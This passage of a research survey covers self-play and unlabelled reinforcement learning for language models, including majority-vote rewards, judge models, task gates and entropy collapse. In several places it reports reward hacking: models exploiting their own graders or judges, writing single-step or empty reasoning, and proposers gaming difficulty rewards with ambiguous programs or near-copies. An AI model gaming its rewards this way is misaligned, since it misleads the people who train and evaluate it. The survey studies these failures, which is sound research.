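Majority voting can assign mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts produce 10 three times, 12 once, and six different wrong answers. Majority voting wrongly rewards the three attempts that answered 10 and wrongly gives zero to the one that answered 12, but it correctly gives zero to the other six. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit" effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, gives an example in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were correct. The effect disappears as the model becomes more certain, and if all ten attempts answer 10, every reward is wrong.

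Another explanation is that each update combines many problems, so errors on individual problems largely cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the weight changes produced by majority voting with those produced by true answers in five models. The two could differ greatly for a single problem but pointed in almost the same direction over a large batch, because errors on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions while the correct signals added up.

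The effect of reward errors depends on whether they have something in common. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged. Reversing 20% according to response length, so that long correct responses lost their reward and short incorrect ones gained it, reduced the cosine between the update's direction and the correct one from 1 to 0.29. When about 31% were reversed this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

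Wilson and colleagues also found that training with majority votes could correct wrong majority answers on other problems. Before training, the most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. After 20 training steps on different problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers still helped more, raising majority-vote accuracy on the whole benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training.

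He et al. ran a more extreme test of the same possibility by training the model on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-reward attempts were mostly wrong. On two other problems, its answers changed from wrong to right. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because these were the same two problems on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly. It already tended to be more confident in its correct attempts at them.

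### Safer use on small datasets

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on problem sets of different sizes. Training remained stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model drifted about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. They suggest that with few problems the model memorises particular answers without changing its general behaviour much.

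This makes majority voting more suitable for test-time training, which trains a model on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate competition, without collapse. He et al. even found gains on other benchmarks after training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. These gains may not reflect better reasoning, since Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

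Training on a small dataset is not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 model that was trained on the 2025 AIME, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. The results of He et al. differ, possibly because they measured accuracy on problems outside the training set, where memorised wrong answers may do less harm.

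*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a reason why larger problem sets are more dangerous. Some weights affect the answer to one problem, while others push all answers in the same direction, for instance toward a particular number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared weights still receive a signal from every problem, and the delay gives them more time to pull all the answers together.

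Ding tested this on a small network that compared the sums of two groups of digits. The network never collapsed when its design prevented any shared push toward one answer, and the collapse returned when Ding added the shared push back. The experiment supports the mechanism, but Ding did not test a large language model, and predictions based on measurements of the network before reinforcement learning were right in only 71% of cases.

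This account is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors mostly cancel within a batch. Their training runs lasted only about 20 steps, and the errors from successive steps already shared a small component, so errors could still build up over hundreds of steps.

Limited outside information can also stabilise majority voting. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that accepts a majority answer only if it passes a check in Lean, a proof checker. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on true answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

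### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues also use collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, the model's answers to a question almost always agree with each other but are wrong. A later collapse suggests that the starting model's confidence was a better guide to correctness.

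The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from training on true answers. The time of collapse predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, which measures how much a model benefits from more attempts. With settings that hasten collapse, the seven tests needed about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training on true answers.

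Seven models are a small sample, and their collapse steps fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195. The measure may therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones but not rank similar models reliably. He and colleagues say the measure needs no true answers, but they define reward accuracy as agreement with the true reward. Using the measure without labels would require another way to detect the collapse.

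### Judging models

A judging model can score work that has no single correct answer. It may be a language model instructed to grade responses, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The judge can also be the agent itself. He and colleagues had models grade their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They class this reward as external because checking the arithmetic is easier than finding the solution, even though the model does the checking itself.

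Around step 200, the accuracy of these grades dropped as the model found ways to exploit its own grading. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from above 60% to above 80% and worked with either of two grading prompts. Its base model, without instruction tuning, learned with only one of them.

Other judges have failed more completely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) drew its only reward from models that score individual reasoning steps. With one judge, the agent eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped, and with another it wrote no steps. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a small model could earn high scores from its judge with poor reasoning. Attempts to block this sometimes reduced every reward to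 zero, and they also harmed training runs that had been working properly.

### Dr. Zero: answers from retrieved documents

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer receives a document, searches for related ones, and writes a question and its answer. The solver may need to connect facts from up to four steps to answer the question. It can also search, and it earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the proposer's.

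The proposer's difficulty reward works much as in Absolute Zero, with five solver attempts per question. The questions are based on documents, but nothing separately checks that the proposer read them correctly. Its prompt requires evidence for every step, and it earns no reward for an answer that no solver attempt matches, which discourages some errors. But the proposer and solver start from the same model, so both may misread a passage in the same way.

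Without the initial document, the average score after one round of training fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. Comparing each question with others that need the same number of steps, instead of generating several questions from each document, cut the computation for training the proposer from 85 to 33 GPU-hours per round.

The evaluation is more reliable than the training reward because it uses reference answers from seven benchmarks. At 3 billion weights, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6%, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, an agent trained on human-written questions. At 7 billion, the scores were 37.2% and 38.4%. The smaller Dr. Zero model did better than Search-R1 on single-step questions but worse on all four sets of multi-step questions.

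Improvement soon levelled off. The larger model's reported average of 37.2% comes from the second round, and its average fell to 36.0% in the third. These results show that an agent can learn to find short facts without human-written training questions. Exact answer matching could not score a research report, so whether the agent can write a reliable one was not tested.

### G-Zero: the effect of a hint

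Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use an intrinsic reward for open-ended requests such as giving advice or writing a story. The proposer writes a request q and a hint h. The solver first responds without the hint, producing the tokens a₁ to a_T. The reward then measures how much less likely this same response becomes when the solver sees the hint:

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

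Here π is the probability the solver gives each token. A δ of 0.05 means the hint makes the tokens about 5% less likely on average. The proposer's reward increases with δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated requests.

The solver then writes a second response with the hint. Training uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights to favour one response over another without a separate reward model. Here the response written with the hint is preferred, so that the solver learns to respond that way without the hint.

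The reward depends on the assumption that hints improve responses. But δ measures only how much a hint changes the solver's predictions, and a misleading hint can change them too. The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer. They also prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best policy if the requests are varied enough and the preferred responses really are better in most cases. An outside check would normally establish the second condition, but the proof assumes it.

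After two rounds, the average score rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for a Qwen3 model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model, both with 8 billion weights. Four of the seven scores in each average come from one test of instruction following. The Qwen model improved from 7.2% to 12.4% on the 2025 AIME, although mathematics and code made up less than a fifth of its training pairs. Programs can check mathematics and instruction following, so the evidence for these small gains is firm. The evidence on open-ended conversation is weaker because another language model judged it, and the score rose for Llama but fell slightly for Qwen.

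### J-Zero: a judge that keeps training

A fixed judge can stop being useful once the solver's responses are all good enough to get similar scores. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and solver. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks on which the solver scores low, and the solver's reward is the judge's score for its response.

The judge learns from pairs of responses ranked by how the models produced them. In one type of pair, the solver's response ranks above the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the answers. The combined response ranks above the solver's direct response to the whole task.

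Chu, Jeon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the loop, to compare the responses. It chose the solver's response over the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It chose the combined response in only 21% of comparisons in the first round and did not choose it more than half the time until the fourth, so many of the labels the judge learned from in the first three rounds were probably wrong. Later, the combined response won about 70% to 80% of comparisons.

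J-Zero's starting judge is an existing reward model with 8 billion weights, so the loop does not begin without outside knowledge of what makes a good response. R-Zero and G-Zero do not use this judge, which makes their comparison with J-Zero uneven. A fairer test of the new method is to freeze the judge:

| Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
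| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a training judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with a frozen judge produced most of the gain, especially on checkable tasks, but improvement levelled off after about three rounds, while the full method kept improving for all ten. The full method's judge also improved on a separate test of reward models, mainly on pairs in which the worse response had the more polished style. Gains were much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score on open-ended tasks rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

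Results on checkable tasks show that learning from a judge can improve mathematics and general reasoning. Results on open-ended tasks show only that other language models prefer the new responses, and these preferences vary between evaluations. On AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general requests, Huang, Liu and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered the score of the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights from 8.9 to 8.0. Chu, Jeon and colleagues, using a different judge and training setup, found that R-Zero raised the same model's score from 12.9 to 18.4.

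## Keeping generated tasks valid, useful and varied

A proposer can earn its reward with tasks that teach the solver little. For example, a program might list two words in an order that changes from run to run. The solver matches the recorded output about half the time, so a difficulty reward like R-Zero's is near its maximum, although the solver can learn nothing from the task. Other tasks have definite answers but do not help the solver with anything else, or give a new description to a skill it has already practised many times.

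### Invalid tasks

A task gate decides which generated tasks may enter training. Absolute Zero's gate, for example, checks for programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a gate matters by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights as both proposer and solver. The solver predicted the output of Python programs. When they turned the gate off, every proposed task that the system could read entered the training pool.

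They also varied the rewards. The solver's grounded reward was 1 for matching Python's output, and its intrinsic reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer always received 1 minus the solve rate, which was calculated using Python's output as the right answer in the grounded version and the proposer's predicted output in the intrinsic version. The researchers then repeated everything in a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

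| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
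| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned with the gate on and collapsed with it off, whichever rewards were used. Without the gate, it also got worse at writing code and at working out a program's input from its output.

Without the gate, a solver trained with the intrinsic reward was giving the same answer in almost every attempt within about 200 steps, with a reward close to 1 and an accuracy close to 0. After the solver had settled on shared answers, bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones because agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks.

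The grounded reward failed in Python for a different reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on the internal order of a set, the way decimals were displayed or other side effects, so the recorded output was no longer a guide to the correct answer. The small language rules out such programs, so a solver trained there with the grounded reward did not need the gate, and its accuracy stayed near its starting level. The intrinsic reward still led to collapse, because a solver's answers can agree with one another and be wrong even when the question is clear.

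The small-language test had only 150 problems, so its gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate on could partly be chance, but the fall from 0.53 to 0.18 is too large to be chance. It is also unclear how long a gate can keep an intrinsic reward stable, because these runs lasted at most 700 steps and He and colleagues' most stable intrinsic-reward training collapsed only after about 1,000. The gate is itself an outside check, since it runs Python even when neither reward does.

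Without the gate, giving only the proposer access to Python's answers seems to have made things worse. When the solver had the intrinsic reward, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree sooner, and that the reward then strengthens this agreement whether or not the answer is right. The evidence is thin, because it compares the speed of two runs that both ended near zero, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

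A real gate may let some bad tasks through. To find out how many the loop could tolerate, the researchers used intrinsic rewards for both roles and admitted a random fraction of the tasks that failed the check. When they admitted 5% of these tasks, the solver's reward on training tasks exceeded its true accuracy by 0.44, up from 0.16 when they admitted none, but accuracy on Python test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even this collapse did not show in an average that included other kinds of coding problem, which was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its level before training.

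Training signals go wrong first because they come from the contaminated pool, while the test problems are clean. A solver can give matching wrong answers to bad tasks and still solve good ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that continued practice on older tasks in the pool also protects its accuracy for a time, though they don't explain this formally. As bad tasks accumulate in the pool, they also lead the proposer to write more of them.

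Even with a strict gate, the supply of tasks ran low. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored ones. Loosening the gate did not help. When the researchers introduced a 5% leak after 150 clean steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. However, a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. The researchers attribute the shortage to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, and recommend occasionally adding outside tasks.

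Tasks outside Python need some other test of validity. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) admits a logic puzzle only if a program confirms that it has exactly one solution. In Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues discard tasks if a program cannot verify their completion, and the proposer gets no reward for them. Where no such program exists, as with essays or advice, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the proposer cannot measure difficulty reliably either, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

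The loop can fail to correct a mistake even when the answer key is correct. According to *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), it can correct a false belief only if the proposer generates a task on which that belief gives the wrong answer, the recorded answer is right, and the solver succeeds sometimes but not always.

Suppose a model wrongly expects Python to round every half upwards, so that 2.5 becomes 3. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 2. Tasks with 2.5 and 4.5 would expose the mistake, but they fit another false rule, that halves always round down. A task with 3.5, which Python rounds to 4, would rule out that second rule. But the model already answers that task correctly, so it is too easy to be used for training. When the researchers planted a false belief in a proposer and asked it for the missing cases, it did not write them.

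### Valid tasks that do not help

In formal mathematics, the Lean proof checker checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty drifts toward convoluted theorems over a long training run. They were trying to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, mostly translations of school, competition and undergraduate problems.

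Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts from a model with 7 billion weights that already specialises in Lean proofs. Separate copies serve as the solver, the proposer and a guide, which grades the proposer's theorems. Each round runs as follows:

1. For every target still unproved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
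3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer receives a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score.

The difficulty score is the same as Absolute Zero's reward, 1 − s, but it is also zero if the solve rate s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide rates a theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if it contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. Its score is

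max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

or zero if complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the system rescales rewards within the batch. If the conclusion had instead joined three unrelated statements with "or", the reward would have been zero at any difficulty.

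The guide is not trained during the run. Its standards came from the researchers, who read theorems generated in a long trial run, found flaws and revised the guide's instructions.

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They counted the targets each method had proved at least once, fitted a curve to the count, and estimated where it would level off. This estimated limit was 7% higher for SGS. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimate by about 1.1%, so the gap is much larger than the uncertainty of the fit. This check does not cover differences between training runs. In 8 million attempts, SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone never proved in 4 million.

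The smaller model trained with SGS also overtook a related model with 671 billion weights, but it had made more than a thousand attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, while the larger model had four attempts. The result shows how far a small model can get by practicing on a fixed set of problems, but it does not show that the small model became the better prover. All these scores count theorems in the training set, so they do not measure transfer to new ones.

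The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the guide's score, the estimated limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fit, though the full method stayed ahead throughout the run. An untrained proposer did even worse, because the solver soon mastered the limited range of theorems it produced. When the proposer saw no targets and had no guide, SGS did no better than reinforcement learning alone, even though the proposer supplied plenty of difficult theorems. Showing the proposer the targets seems to have mattered more than scoring its theorems.

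The version without the guide produced far more theorems that the solver could train on. But over time, more than 80% of their conclusions joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) address the same drift mathematically. They treat theorems as a network and prove that a proposer moving through it at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if the network is well connected. To discourage contrived theorems, they propose a measure of the training theorems' diversity and a proposer that tries to increase it.

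Rewarding relevance can also encourage copying. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 targets but showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved. In this setup, the reward compared the weight changes that a new task would cause with those that the old proof would cause. A copy with renamed variables scores highly, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies.

The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems, which kept the rate of near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 onward. With this change, the solver had proved 2,031 targets by round 150, compared with 2,010 under a plain difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computation. Each reward was tested in a single run, so the small difference in targets may be chance. A reward for different wording alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so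 being different from the original was not enough to make a theorem useful.

### Varied wording, repeated skills

To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by shared wording and lowers the reward for questions in large groups. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe two ways a proposer can avoid this penalty. It can return to questions from earlier rounds, because the penalty covers only the current batch, and it can change the wording without changing the mathematics.

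One generated question asks for the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5. Another changes only the divisors, to 5, 7 and 11. Three more ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and differ only in wording.

R-Diverse compares solutions instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function, with neutral names such as x and y in place of chickens and rabbits. A second model converts the function into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the solutions are. The system stores the lists from every round and subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward:

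½·max(0, m − 0.5) + ½·max(0, a − 0.25)

m is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and a is its average similarity to all stored questions. With m = 0.9 and a = 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half of the system's highest difficulty reward. About 30% of the solver's training set also comes from earlier rounds, so that it keeps its older skills.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

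| Qwen3 model | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion weights | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was only slightly ahead after three rounds, and its main advantage was that it kept improving. Repetition probably explains much of R-Zero's decline over this period, because R-Diverse also uses majority voting, the other possible cause, and still improved in every round. On the smaller model, the final score fell to 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and to 50.5 when the penalties compared wording instead of solutions.

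Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether new questions duplicated earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two questions that use the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The trends are more informative, especially the fall in R-Diverse, because each round adds more old questions that a new one could match. R-Diverse's tasks also stayed suitably difficult, with the solver answering about half of each new set correctly. However, the method depends on translating questions into code, which may not work for less formal subjects.

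*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts the proposer's vocabulary instead of its reward. For each batch, the method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could write, except those it needs for formatting. This may remove a word that a familiar template depends on, and the proposer cannot settle on a fixed substitute because the blocked tokens change with every batch.

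The researchers measured variety in several ways. Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct question types, so a hundred identical questions score 1 and a hundred completely unrelated ones score 100. Epiplexity measures how much a fresh model can learn by training on the questions.

In ordinary R-Zero with the smaller model, average difficulty jumped from 0.50 to 0.86 between the first and second rounds, after which the Vendi score and epiplexity levelled off. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout and gave no warning. With 25% of tokens blocked, the Vendi score was about 15 points higher and epiplexity about 35% higher. The effect on the solver, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, depended on its size:

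| Qwen3 model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion weights | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

About 70% of the larger model's 4.4-point gain comes from two competition tests with only 40 and 30 questions. The rise from 23.1% to 27.7% on OlympiadBench is firmer evidence because that test has 910 questions. Blocking tokens lowered the score from 38.8% to 37.4% when a larger proposer wrote questions for a smaller solver, so the method does not suit every pairing.

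Blocking tokens also made the answers less reliable. In this version of R-Zero, the solver trains on the answer that the proposer states. By the fifth round, with 25% of tokens blocked, the larger model produced 1,408 questions of suitable difficulty, and an outside model judged 325 of the stated answers correct. Without blocking, 163 of 510 were judged correct, which is about half as many but a larger share (32% compared with 23%).

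Dineen and colleagues tested the questions themselves by keeping only those whose answers another outside model confirmed, then training a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model reached 41.3% with the more varied questions and 38.2% with the ordinary ones. The variety was therefore probably useful in itself, and a stricter gate might preserve more of the benefit.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) intervenes earlier, by giving the proposer targets for the structure of its problems and adjusting those targets during training. It also drops any problem that the solver solves in all or none of eight attempts.

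### Signs to watch during a run

Yang and colleagues recommend tracking the solver's accuracy, the spread of solve rates, the novelty of the tasks and the share of proposals that the gate rejects. If the proposer works from documents, another warning sign is that questions keep coming from the same few documents. The experiments in this section point to more specific signs, some of which require correct answers to a sample of the training tasks. A program can supply these answers for code, but other tasks may need people or a stronger model.

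| Sign | Likely problem | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on training tasks pulls away from checked accuracy on the same tasks | The solver agrees on wrong answers | Pu and colleagues, with a gate leak of only 5% |
| Accuracy falls on the practised type of task while a broader average holds up | Collapse hidden by the average | Pu and colleagues, with a leak of 40% |
| Very few proposals enter the training pool | The proposer has run out of suitable tasks | Pu and colleagues, late in training with a strict gate |
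| Usable tasks become more numerous and much longer, but progress on the targets does not speed up | Artificial complexity | Bailey and colleagues, without the guide |
| New tasks closely match the example in the proposer's prompt | Copying | *CompassPlay*, before the change to its reward |
| Solutions resemble those from earlier rounds although the wording differs | Recycled skills | Li and colleagues, in R-Zero |
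| Average difficulty jumps after the first round and measures of variety stop rising | Early narrowing of the proposer | Dineen and colleagues, in R-Zero |
| Solve rates cluster at 0 and 1 | The solver's attempts have become too alike, leaving the proposer without a reward | Bailey and colleagues, with a different update rule for the solver |

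## Keeping the learner able to explore and change

A solver can stop improving even when its tasks are valid and its rewards are correct. Training may have made its attempts so similar that it no longer finds better ones, or made its weights slow to change. Similar attempts can also cut off the supply of tasks. In Self-Guided Self-Play, for example, the proposer lost its reward once the solver's attempts became too similar.

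### How one successful method crowds out others

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of options:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. A language model's policy entropy is the average of H over the tokens it writes. Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy to near zero during training, after which the model writes almost the same thing on every attempt.

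Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts and by method B in 5%, and fails in the other 55%. Both methods are correct. Each update doubles the weight of a method that earned a reward, halves the weight of failures and rescales the total to 100%. If no attempt happens to use B, the probabilities change like this:

| Updates | Method A | Method B | Failures | Entropy | Chance that eight attempts include B |
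|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 0.85 | 34% |
| 1 | 71.1% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 0.73 | 30% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.18 | 11% |

The success rate rises from 45% to 98%, but method B becomes less than a third as likely as before. The chance that B never appears in three consecutive groups of eight attempts is about 37%. B's decline does no harm on this problem, but B may be the only method that works on another.

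Even when B does appear, the first update raises A's score eight times as much as B's, because a basic policy-gradient update changes an option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*). Entropy falls when likely options have high advantages and rises when a rare option has a high advantage. In the paper's measurements, probability and advantage stayed positively related throughout training, so entropy kept falling. A few tokens dominated this effect. The covariance, which measures how strongly probability and advantage vary together, averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 for all tokens.

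Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and coding. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Their results fit the equation

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on separate test problems and a and b depend on the model and its training data. Exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so it is 2 for an even choice between two tokens and 1 for a certain choice. Accuracy rises as this number falls, up to a ceiling of b − a. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

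The fit does not prove that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, since the same updates change both. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have produced different patterns. Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful variety. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that in some trained models, token choices became more varied while final answers became less varied.

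Entropy collapse also harms loops that take rewards from the model's own confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### Does training add abilities?

If training narrows a policy, the trained model may fail on problems that its starting model could sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in both mathematics and coding, where a guess almost never passes every test. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k tested.

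Lost entropy explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the starting model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method from Nvidia, supports a more optimistic view. Its developers argued that the limit appears mainly in subjects the starting model already knows well, and that reinforcement learning can add abilities elsewhere. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion weights. It trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and logic puzzles, with 16 attempts per task. To keep the model exploring, the developers dropped tasks that it always or never solved, loosened the clipping and periodically reset the reference model in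 the KL penalty.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, compared this model with its starting model question by question. They allowed at least 1,024 attempts at each question and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

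Chance alone would have produced about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain this gap. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the developers' argument, but 113 of the losses were also outside mathematics.

Both sides could find support in the puzzle results. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the ProRL model solved 96% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40% for the starting model.

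Pass@k can show that a model has become less likely to find a solution within a given number of attempts, but not that a problem was impossible for the starting model, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. If 256 attempts all fail, the true solve rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, that limit falls to about 0.04%. A correct final answer also does not show whether the model used a new method to reach it.

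On long problems, sharpening is hard to distinguish from a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Pass@256 would then suggest a new ability, even though the model could already do each step most of the time.

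Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested whether falling pass@k hides real gains. They trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion weights, using eight attempts per problem. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated solve rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike. The estimate is rough. A problem with a true solve rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 92%.

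On two difficult benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

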